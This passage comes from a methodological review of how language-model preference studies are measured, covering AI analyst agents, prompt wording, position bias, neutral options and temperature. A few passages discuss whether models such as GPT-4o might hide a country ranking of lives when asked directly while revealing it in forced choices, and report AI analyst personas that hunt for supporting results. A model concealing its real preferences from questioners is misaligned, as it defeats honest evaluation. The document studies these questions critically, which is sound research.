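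Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, build the same idea into a statistic. Their m-value measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that a researcher might have chosen. If a result *t* has a share *L* of those analyses at or below it and a share *H* at or above it, then

$$m = 2\min(L, H)$$

An m-value of 0.03 means that only 1.5% of the analyses are at least as extreme in that direction. The statistic is meaningless without a specified distribution of analyses, which Miao and colleagues require researchers to declare. The same applies to claims such as "80% of specifications agree". Short and colleagues add that these shares are not probabilities of being correct. A result isn't more likely to be true because more of the listed specifications produce it.

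An incomplete list of specifications also limits some conclusions more than others. Two equivalent prompts with clearly different results are enough to show that a finding depends on wording, but however many prompts give the same result, an untested one could still give a different result.

### Who should draw up the list

The simplest approach is for the author to list the defensible specifications. Authors know the design best, but they also know which options might produce embarrassing results. Short and colleagues recommend preregistering both the list and the reasons for it, which prevents an author from removing options after seeing the results. Preregistration doesn't help with options the author left out from the start, either because they didn't think of them or because they expected them to be troublesome.

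Another approach is to collect the options that other researchers have published. This is harder to manipulate and shows how widely practice varies, but Short and colleagues warn that it inherits publication bias and the habits of the field. If nearly every published study demands a one-letter answer, nearly every option on the list will too.

Independent experts can question those habits. They can agree on a list of specifications, or each can submit the one they would have used. The main problem is the amount of work required. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that a study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in which 164 teams were given the same financial data, involved 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work.

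In 2026, several groups had AI agents propose specifications and separate reviewers reject the invalid ones. All reanalysed existing data, such as social surveys, medical records and market prices, and none asked a language model about its preferences.

### AI analysts and their reviewers

Bertran and colleagues told each AI analyst which quantity to estimate, so that disagreements would not simply reflect different targets. They used four language models and five personas, ranging from one told that the hypothesis was implausible to one encouraged to hunt for supporting results. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of 4,946 (67%). It rejected 57% of the runs by the most result-hunting persona and 21% of those by the sceptical one, but persona still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed. Across the three data sets, these two personas' rates of support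 for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points.

Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs but no instruction to reach a particular result. On each of four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, 20 agents held one view and 20 the other. Each agent tried 100 specifications and reported one. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report. The majority passed 31 (78%), although the reviewers often disagreed. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with the same opposing views.

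To map the options more widely, Miao and colleagues added neutral agents and kept every specification that passed review, not just the ones the agents reported. For immigration, this left 4,392 specifications, of which 71% gave a negative effect. The choice that mattered most was whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving. Del Giudice and Gangestad would probably object to combining these, because a large settled population and a sudden rise in arrivals could affect public opinion differently. The reviewers checked each analysis separately for major errors, which can't establish whether two sound analyses estimate the same effect. Some of the spread may therefore come from combining analyses that answer different questions. That wouldn't account for the effect of the agents' beliefs, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed in advance which quantity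 to estimate.

In a pilot by Gao and Xiao, 150 agents tested six hypotheses about one set of stock-market data. The agents disagreed, but they explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had. Different models consistently favoured different measures. Written AI peer review barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, mainly because the agents imitated those reports. Running more copies of the same model therefore seems a poor way to find options that the model tends to overlook.

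Gao and Xiao divided the work among several agents. One lists the possible choices in a published paper, and another rates their validity before any estimates exist. Others then run and check the analyses. Applying this method to ten papers in a management journal produced 1,755 estimates. The share of valid specifications in which a published conclusion kept its direction and stayed significant ranged from 0 to 78%. The low figures depend heavily on the rating agent. In several papers, the conclusion failed mainly because that agent required a stricter significance test than the original analysis used.

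In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce findings from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry and then change one analytical choice at a time. The agents flagged 55 of 579 findings (9.5%) as open to a major change. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and decided that nine did not show a consequential change under a defensible alternative. The tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few for a precise error rate, but they suggest that an unreviewed list of AI-generated objections will make findings look more fragile than they are.

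For a preference study, AI agents would have to write prompts as well as analyses. Using several models from different developers would be sensible, since one model may keep producing the same kinds of wording. The reviewers would also need to check whether each pair of prompts is meant to measure the same quantity, and to finish before anyone collects an answer.

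## Question wording, layout and the order of options

Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details such as separators, capital letters and spacing in the prompts for standard test tasks. The scores varied widely, even for larger models. Preference questions have no correct answers to show which layout works best, so researchers can only change the prompt and see how much the finding changes.

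### Fifty paraphrases

Blumer and colleagues tested wording on numbers below 1,000, common American first names, and the names of invented cities. For each kind of item, they asked about 200 pairs in both orders under all 50 of their paraphrases, which makes 20,000 comparisons per model. They then looked for features that made an item more likely to be chosen.

Averaged over all prompts, some preferences were strong and similar in all five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. The models chose the larger number 70–79% of the time, a net preference of about 0.4 to 0.6. They chose the name that was more common among babies born in 2020 65–75% of the time, but the name that was more common in 1960 only 34–42% of the time.

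An average like this could hide large disagreements between prompts, so Blumer and colleagues also calculated a separate win rate for each prompt. Each rate comes from at most 400 comparisons. For a feature that distinguishes the two items in every pair, sampling noise would typically move the rate by about 0.025. They plotted 21 sets of per-prompt win rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all 21 were more spread out than noise could explain. The spread was usually widest for numbers. Some features made an item more likely to be chosen under one prompt and less likely under another.

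Other preferences held under almost every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the list of invented cities itself, in consecutive groups that each shared a theme. When choosing between them, it consistently favoured ancient cities such as Babylon, places from mythology, and towns from the video game *The Sims 4*. It consistently avoided names based on chess or on medieval trades, such as Cooper's Barrel.

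Blumer and colleagues estimate that the prompt accounts for 1–20% of the variation in the results, depending on the model and the kind of item. These percentages understate the prompt's effect on averaged results, because the total variation includes the randomness of individual answers, which mostly disappears when a researcher averages hundreds of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on numbers, the prompt's share is 10%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the win rate. If that applied to its preference for larger numbers, two fairly ordinary prompts could give win rates of 0.62 and 0.78, or net preferences of 0.24 and 0.56. Gemini 3 Flash seems less sensitive, since its prompt effect was not significant for numbers or names.

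The most extreme prompt was "which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose whichever name or city came first alphabetically. The same prompt also produced the most consistent choices between numbers. In an earlier data set that covered every pair, a single ranking of the numbers matched all but 0.2% of the choices. When the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy", the best ranking failed to match a third of them. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a prompt measures a preference, since the prompt with the most consistent answers probably measured how the model sorts a list.

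The "put first" wording poses a different question, so it doesn't belong in the multiverse by Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard. A careful reader could have removed it before data collection. "Please identify your preferred option" is a harder case because it was also an occasional outlier. But it matches exactly what the study was meant to measure, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

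### Survey answers and cover letters

Researchers can also keep a question's wording and change the form in which the model answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did this with 180 questions from international opinion surveys and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had a four-point answer scale, such as "very important" to "not at all important". They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number.

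The size of the resulting shifts was judged against the differences between people in 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. So when a study claims that a model's values are closer to one country's than another's, the result could depend on the format.

The exact effect sizes are hard to interpret because the published formula multiplies each average by its share of the sample before subtracting one from the other. With equal shares, this gives half the real gap. With shares of 60% and 40%, two identical averages of 0.5 would give an effect of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The p-values avoid this problem because Khan and colleagues obtained them by shuffling the ratings between formats and recalculating the same statistic.

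In their second, less direct experiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural contrasts. The models then rated the letters. The set-ups varied whether the models compared the two letters or rated each separately, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the models answered as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and whether they gave reasons before the rating or gave none. The table gives the effect of each change, with an asterisk where p < .01.

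| Cultural contrast | Comparing or rating separately | Scale length | Role | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| High or low power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
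| High or low uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Thirteen of the 24 effects have an asterisk, and every contrast has at least one. The columns are not directly comparable, because the first and last use the odd formula and the middle two use a standard deviation across three conditions.

Khan and colleagues call these design choices non-semantic, but that label doesn't fit some of them well. They argue that the three roles should not lead to different views of a letter's quality. But a hiring manager has more reason than a career coach to care whether an applicant plans to stay for ten years, so the role could reasonably change the answer. Changing the length of the scale also changes whether the model can stay neutral, because only the five-point version has a midpoint. That difference was decisive when Khan and colleagues re-tested GPT-4o's choices between lives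 in different countries.

### The Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad and colleagues, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Takemoto later gave similar dilemmas to language models and reported that they mostly shared some human preferences, such as saving people over pets. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined Takemoto's study and found a problem in how it generated the scenarios.

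Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", but the program had not balanced which outcome appeared as which case. In the gender scenarios, Case 1 spared the men 6,249 times and the women 2,126 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to spare men 75% of the time, a net preference of 0.49. A model that always answered "Case 2" would have shown an equally strong preference for women.

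When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

They then regenerated the scenarios so that each kind of person was equally likely to appear in either case. One version of OLMo, another small model, chose "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 scenarios, and most of its preferences were close to zero. Larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 still had preferences on several dimensions, but many of these preferences differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

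With the balanced scenarios, Oh and Demberg made further small changes to the prompt and counted how often a model changed its decision:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two scenarios | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Swap the labels but leave the scenarios in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Use "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
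| Put double bars between the sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Ask "Can you respond with one word only?" | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

Mistral 7B changed its decision in 78% of cases when the scenarios swapped positions, but in only 10% when the labels were swapped. A model that mostly chooses by position in the prompt would behave this way.

Some of these changes are sampling noise. Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6, so a model could give two different answers to the same prompt. A model that gives its usual answer 94% of the time would disagree with itself in about 11% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B changed its decision that often after the double bars were added, so the bars may have had no effect. But noise is unlikely to account for much more than 11%, so swapping the labels must have caused most of the 37% of changes seen in that test.

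### Why fitted utilities look stable

Mazeika and colleagues made some of the same changes and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reworded the question, translated their prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, altered the punctuation, relabelled the options as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", and placed the question after long extracts from software projects. Each time, they fitted a new set of utilities and correlated it with the others. They report strong correlations throughout, for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

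One reason for the disagreement is the range of outcomes. Almost any wording will put a free kayak above an asteroid strike. Suppose that the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and that each wording shifts each outcome's utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between two wordings would then be 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96. For a group of similar outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same shifts would reduce the correlation to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.5. The correlation across all 500 outcomes is therefore weak evidence for a claim about similar outcomes, such as lives saved in two countries. A researcher would need to calculate the correlation for those outcomes alone.

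The measured effect of a format change also depends on the statistic. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of utilities follow a straight line. If a new format raised every rating by 0.3, the correlation would still be perfect, but Khan and colleagues' formula would give a shift of 0.15 (with equal shares), which is larger than the between-country figure they use for comparison. Oh and Demberg counted individual decisions, which can change a great deal without affecting the overall preference. If 10% of decisions switch from sparing men to sparing women and another 10% switch the other way, 20% of decisions have changed but the net preference has not.

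The studies also used different models. Mazeika and colleagues changed the option labels in GPT-4o, whereas Oh and Demberg changed them in open models, most of which were much smaller. In the Moral Machine tests, the largest model was the least affected by the change to "(A)" and "(B)". Some changes were also bigger than others, since asking for reasons gives the model a new task and a typing error does not. Mazeika and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o ranks very different outcomes consistently under minor changes to the prompt, but it doesn't show that a close comparison would survive Khan and colleagues' changes.

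Finally, Mazeika and colleagues' averaging over the two orders would mostly have cancelled any habit of choosing by position.

### When averaging hides position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or averaging over both orders, which can make a large difference. When Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) randomised the order of survey answers in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, the models' apparent opinions moved towards an even split.

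Suppose a researcher asks a model 20 times whether a town should have a library or a park, ten times in each order, and the model always picks the first option. The library gets all ten votes when it comes first and none when it comes second. The average is 50%, a net preference of 0, so the model looks indifferent. A model that was indifferent and picked at random would also average about 50%, but the library would get about five votes in each order. The researcher can tell the two models apart from the separate results for each order, but not from the average.

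Counterbalancing works better when the bias is only partial. If the model chooses the library 90% of the time when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed second, the average of 70% is a sensible estimate of how often the model would choose it without the bias. This assumes that the bias adds as much in one order as it takes away in the other.

Blumer and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how a strong bias towards the first option can make a preference look weak. Haiku chose the first name in 82% of comparisons, so it must have picked the first name in both orders at least 64% of the time. Each of those cases gives one win to each name, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. The name that was more popular in 2020 won 65% of Haiku's comparisons, the lowest figure of the five models. Outside that 64% of cases, however, the more popular name won about 92% of comparisons. Haiku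 may therefore like modern names as much as the other models do when position doesn't decide its answer.

### Position lock

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, studied this problem in nine models in July 2026. They wrote 18 workplace and personal dilemmas, such as a choice between candour and care, and collected 40 one-letter answers to each, half with the options in each order. Their index measures how far each model's choices were from an even split. In this report's terms, it is the average size of the net preference, ignoring its direction. It is 1 if a model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it is evenly divided on all of them.

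They also counted the dilemmas on which a model mostly gave the same letter in both orders, which they call position lock. The three models with the lowest scores had the most locked dilemmas:

| Model | Average size of net preference | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |

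On one dilemma, Opus answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so its average across the two orders was exactly 50%. Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues acknowledge that most of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a locked dilemma can contribute very little to the index.

About six of the 18 dilemmas should look locked by chance if a model picks at random. With 20 answers in each order, such a model has a 41% chance of a majority for "A", the same for "B", and an 18% chance of a tie, so the same letter wins a majority in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412², or 34%. DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above that level, but Sonnet is not (p ≈ .12), so its low score could partly reflect real indifference.

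Opus scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it wasn't locked, which is far from indifference, and 0.17 on the other eleven. The 0.62 is not a corrected estimate for the full set, because the seven dilemmas are a selected group and Opus may have had stronger preferences about them.

The lock also depended on text that the researchers hadn't written. They had reached Opus through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds hidden instructions to the prompt. When they sent the same dilemmas directly to the model, the number of locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 7 and the index rose from 0.34 to 0.66. Allowing the model to reason reduced the number further, to 4. To test whether added instructions could cause shifts like this, the researchers wrote some of their own in a similar style. These instructions changed the share of answers for each side by 0.17 on average but didn't reproduce the results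 from Anthropic's program, so the program's exact effect remains unexplained. But a researcher who varies only the visible question may be missing an influential part of the prompt.

### Korean and English

Won and colleagues wrote the dilemmas in Korean, then repeated the study with English translations on every model except DeepSeek. The share of answers for each side changed by about 0.20 on average, or 0.40 in net preference. With 40 answers per dilemma, sampling noise alone would change the share by at most about 0.09 on average. The preferred side changed in two to six of the 18 dilemmas, depending on the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences were much more stable across languages, but the outcomes they compared were further apart in value than the two sides of a dilemma.

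Won and colleagues report that translation changed the models' scores but not their ordering. This is true of the pair they emphasise, since Opus scored lower than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both languages, at 0.66 against 0.85 in Korean and 0.82 against 0.98 in English. They also state that Opus remained the lowest of the four Anthropic models, but in their table Sonnet scored slightly lower in English, at 0.81.

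The full ordering of the eight models changed considerably between the two languages. GPT-5.4 rose from seventh to second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fourth to last. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.3. Several models are within 0.02 of each other, so some of these changes mean little. Still, someone looking for the least committed model would choose Opus from the Korean results and, by a margin of 0.01, Gemini from the English ones.

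## Forced choice against a neutral option

Averaging over both orders can cancel a habit of choosing by position, but it can't show whether a model would rather not choose. Every prompt in *Utility Engineering* required a choice, including those about whose lives to save. From the answers, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they described "deeply ingrained biases". *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a later informal study by Arctotherium that used a similar method, gives the full ranking from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. On these figures, one Nigerian life was worth about 20 American ones.

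### Adding a midpoint

Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option contributed to this ranking. They asked GPT-4o about all 55 pairs of the same 11 countries, in both directions, three times. Each time, the model rated its preference between saving the life of a person from one country and saving the life of a person from the other. One version of the question used a four-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", which forced the model to favor one option. The other used a five-point scale with a midpoint, "No preference".

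On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison. It gave 330 answers (three trials of 110 questions), so if the answers are independent, we can be 95% confident that it takes a side less than 1% of the time under this prompt. On the four-point scale, which has no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found.

The four-point result is less certain than the five-point one, because Khan and colleagues give no significance test for the differences between countries. Each country's score is an average of 60 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model had picked at random between the two "somewhat prefer" answers, each score would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the highest and lowest of the 11 would typically be about 0.07 apart, so only a wider gap would need an explanation other than chance.

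Khan and colleagues also averaged the ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities and derived exchange rates from them. This difference in method has little effect on the five-point result. If a model has no preference in any pair, any sensible utility fit will give one life the same utility in every country. In the curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, the utility of one life is $b$, because $\ln 1 = 0$. So $b$ is the same for every country, and one life in any country trades for one life in any other. Exchange rates could still differ for larger numbers of people if $a$ differed between countries, but Khan and colleagues didn't ask about larger numbers.

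The method matters more for the forced choices. If two countries have the same $a$, an exchange rate of ten to one means a gap of $2.3a$ in $b$. If the combined spread of the two utilities is 1, a model with an $a$ of 0.5 chooses one Japanese life over one American life about 88% of the time, and a model with an $a$ of 0.1 does so only 59% of the time. But the second model would also save ten people over one person *from the same country* only 59% of the time. Its exchange rate would look shocking mainly because the model barely responds to the number of people saved. Neither the ratio alone nor a rating averaged over one-for-one choices distinguishes these cases.

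### What "no preference" could mean

Mazeika and colleagues argue that averaging over both orders already captures indifference. Khan and colleagues also averaged over both orders, but GPT-4o rated every pair of countries equal when a neutral answer was available and still produced a ranking under forced choice. Either GPT-4o has a preference that doesn't appear when a neutral answer is available, or forced choice can create a ranking where the model has no preference, even after averaging.

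Mazeika and colleagues favour the first explanation. They wrote in their original paper that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people "if asked outright", and that the preference only shows up across many choices. Training could produce this pattern. Khan and colleagues mention that developers typically fine-tune models to win evaluators' approval, and few evaluators would approve of a model that ranked nationalities. The unanimous answers also fit this explanation. A model with a faint preference and no rule against expressing it would probably have answered "somewhat prefer" at least once in 330 attempts at temperature 1.

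However, a model can follow a rule because it holds the value that the rule expresses. People also learn from others that lives count equally, and this doesn't suggest that they secretly believe otherwise. If a denial can never count as evidence against the claim, the claim needs evidence other than forced choices.

The second explanation is that the forced answers come from a tie-break. Someone who values all lives equally but has to pick might choose the person from the poorer country every time. Their answers would form a consistent ranking, but they would switch to the other side as soon as it had one more person to save. It is hard to explain exchange rates of ten or twenty to one this way, unless the model's choices also depend little on the number of people saved.

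A general habit of choosing the middle of the scale is less plausible. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and four other models compared pairs of job application letters on a five-point scale with the same "No preference" midpoint, and the pooled ratings were widely spread.

The neutral answer itself is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model values the two lives equally, or that it declines to rank them. Mazeika and colleagues describe the second possibility in their account of decision theory, where they call it a preferential gap. Unequal numbers would help to separate the two. Suppose a researcher asks about two Americans and one Japanese person, and keeps the neutral option:

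| What the model is like | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| It values all lives equally | Save the two Americans |
| It declines to rank people by country | No preference |
| It values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, and reports this | Save the Japanese person |

A model that held the ten-to-one preference but concealed it might also answer "no preference", so this test isn't conclusive. It would still be more informative than comparing one life with one life, where a model that values lives equally and a model that refuses to rank them give the same answer. Khan and colleagues therefore claim more than their data support in stating that GPT-4o "equally values human lives" when it can choose neutrality.

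Mazeika and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the re-test in print. The version of *Utility Engineering* published at NeurIPS later in 2025 doesn't cite Khan and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues moved the exchange rates to an appendix but kept the claim, and they write in the main text that models deny such rankings "in direct queries" while the aggregate rates reveal them. They would presumably see 330 neutral answers as another denial.

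The original paper does report some evidence that forced choices predict other answers. It asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether the reply matched the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models' replies matched more than 60% of the time. But these questions also require the model to name something, and models are under little pressure to be neutral about paintings. The result is therefore better evidence that forced choice measures taste than that it measures how a model values people.

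Khan and colleagues' re-test rules out an unqualified claim that GPT-4o values American lives at a tenth of Japanese ones, but not the narrower claim that it leans towards some countries when it has to pick. The two claims concern different target quantities, so forced-choice versions and versions with a neutral option belong in separate multiverses, as Del Giudice and Gangestad's classes imply.

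### Stated values and decisions in dilemmas

A neutral option can also change how consistent a model appears to be. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 24 models endorse in the abstract with the values their decisions favour in particular situations. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences, though "revealed" applies only loosely here because the models only wrote down what they would do.

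The study used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which an earlier team had drawn from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, it asked each model which of two values should generally take priority, and the model had to choose one. Each model gave 1,200 answers, covering all 240 ordered pairs in five wordings. The study ranked the values by the share of comparisons they won.

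For the revealed preferences, each model chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, many of which gave it a job as an AI system, such as monitoring a clinical trial. Each action had labels for the values that supported it. If the model reported a lie, truthfulness might get a win and the values behind staying silent a loss. Mahajan and colleagues converted these results into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players, and used them to produce a second ranking of the 16 values.

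They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They did this under three protocols, with neutral answers of two kinds, "equal" and "depends":

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
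| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a correlation of 0.2 or more will often occur by chance. The first protocol therefore provides no good evidence that Llama's stated values match its decisions at all, while the second provides strong evidence that they do.

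Allowing neutral answers can also change whether more capable models appear more consistent. For the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, Mahajan and colleagues checked whether more capable models had better-matched rankings. The correlation between capability and match was −0.20 with forced answers throughout, 0.58 with neutral answers allowed only for stated preferences, and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed on both sides. Only the 0.58 was significant (p = .02), and it was not significant with a Pearson correlation (p = .11). Someone who ran only the second protocol could therefore report that consistency improves with capability.

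### Why dropping neutral answers changes the ranking

In all three protocols, Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values using only the answers that took a side. They explain that keeping the neutral answers would produce many ties, and a rank correlation needs a clear order. They acknowledge that this choice affects their results.

In the second protocol, the neutral option probably removes noise. If a model has no view on whether privacy or respect matters more, a forced answer will depend on the wording or the order, and one of the two values will wrongly count as preferred. A model that can answer "depends" will do so in many of these cases, and the remaining answers will reflect its clearer priorities. Those priorities then match its decisions in the dilemmas, which are plentiful because they are still forced.

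The 0.7 correlation covers less than it appears to, because it ignores neutral answers, which every model gave to at least 48% of the stated questions. Llama's firm priorities match its forced decisions, but it had no firm priority on many pairs of values. The prompts' wording may also have changed along with the answer options. Mahajan and colleagues say that the forced protocol reproduces the earlier team's method, whose prompts varied a lot in wording, and that they wrote five prompts with more uniform wording. If they used the new prompts only with the neutral options, better wording could account for part of the rise.

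The third protocol drops neutral answers from the dilemmas as well, which leaves very few answers for some models. Variants of Mistral's 8B model gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma.

Suppose a model faces 200 dilemmas, each between two of four values, so that each value appears 100 times. When the model has to choose, its choices rank the values in the same order as its stated preferences, with truthfulness first and creativity last. When it may stay neutral, it does so in 193 dilemmas and picks a value in seven.

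| Value | Wins when forced | Wins among the answers left | Win rate, neutral answers dropped | Win rate, neutral answers counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 65 of 100 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 48.5% |
| Privacy | 55 of 100 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Care | 45 of 100 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 50.5% |
| Creativity | 35 of 100 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 51% |

Dropping the neutral answers reverses the order and changes its rank correlation with the stated preferences from 1 to −1. Creativity ranks first because the model chose it in two dilemmas and was neutral in the others that involved it. If the model had been neutral in those two as well, creativity would have no rank.

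Counting each neutral answer as half a win doesn't fix the rank correlation, because the order is still reversed. But the order now means little, since all four values are within 2.5 percentage points of each other. A rank correlation treats a gap of one point the same as a gap of thirty, so it indicates strong disagreement even though the four values are nearly tied.

The example is extreme, but small numbers make wrong orderings common. If a model favours one value over another in 60% of cases and only three non-neutral answers are left, the majority will favour the wrong value 35% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models from the correlations if more than 99% of their answers were neutral. A model just below that limit would have about 30 of its 3,000 dilemma answers left for ranking 16 values. They used temperature 0 and argue that the rankings therefore don't reflect random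 generation. That is true of repeated runs on the same dilemmas, but a different set of dilemmas could still have produced different non-neutral answers.

The decisive answers that remain may also be unrepresentative. For example, a model might take a side only when one action is plainly illegal, which would push the values on the legal side to the top of the ranking. Researchers could estimate how much of the fall in correlation comes from having fewer answers by deleting forced answers at random until the same number remained. If the correlation fell just as far, the smaller number of answers would be enough to explain the fall, but if it fell less, the decisive answers would have to differ systematically from the rest.

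So the near-zero correlations are poor evidence that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable under these conditions and recommend that researchers model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

Net preference accounts for this because its denominator includes the neutral answers. In the earlier example of the library and the park, adding a neutral option reduced the net preference from 0.2 to 0.04. Dropping the neutral answers would bring it back to 0.2. Discarding neutral answers therefore mostly undoes the effect of adding the option. In Khan and colleagues' data, it would leave nothing to analyse.

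It also helps to distinguish between kinds of neutral answer. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends", whereas Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time. "Depends" is arguably the best answer to whether privacy should outrank truthfulness in general, because the question omits the facts needed to decide. It makes less sense as an answer to a detailed dilemma, which supplies those facts. With a single "no preference" option, like the one Khan and colleagues offered, researchers can't tell whether a model rates the choices equally or would pick one given more information.

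Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. A few models improved slightly, but many got worse, including all the Claude models. One possible reason is that the instructions imposed an order the model had never asserted. If a model had answered "depends" for most pairs, its 16-place ranking came from the minority of pairs on which it took a side, but the instructions applied that ranking to every dilemma.

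### Open-ended questions

Researchers had a similar argument about language models' politics before these studies. Many had given models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire whose four answers run from strong disagreement to strong agreement with no midpoint. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) compared forced answers with open-ended ones and found that the models' apparent opinions changed. Khan and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that small changes in phrasing can matter more than the differences between the measured preferences.

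Later work has extended this to other values. Mahajan and colleagues report that another team's paper, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), found that models shifted from "protective" values, such as avoiding harm, to "personal" ones, such as the user's autonomy, when they gave open-ended answers instead of picking one of two. A neutral option would not have revealed this shift, because the models still favoured some values over others and only the favoured values changed. But with open-ended answers, someone has to decide which value a paragraph of advice supports, which adds another decision to the multiverse.

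## Decoding, parsing and aggregation

Researchers who use the same prompt can still report different preferences, because they may choose different ways to select each token (decoding), turn a reply into a vote (parsing), or combine the votes (aggregation).

### A 55% lean at different temperatures

A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the standard rule for turning the scores into probabilities:

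$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and τ is the temperature. With two candidates, the rule raises the odds between them to the power 1/τ. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the library a probability of 0.55 and the park 0.45, which are odds of 1.22 to 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 1.49 to 1 and raises the library's probability to 0.60.

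| Temperature | Share choosing the library | Net preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.05 |

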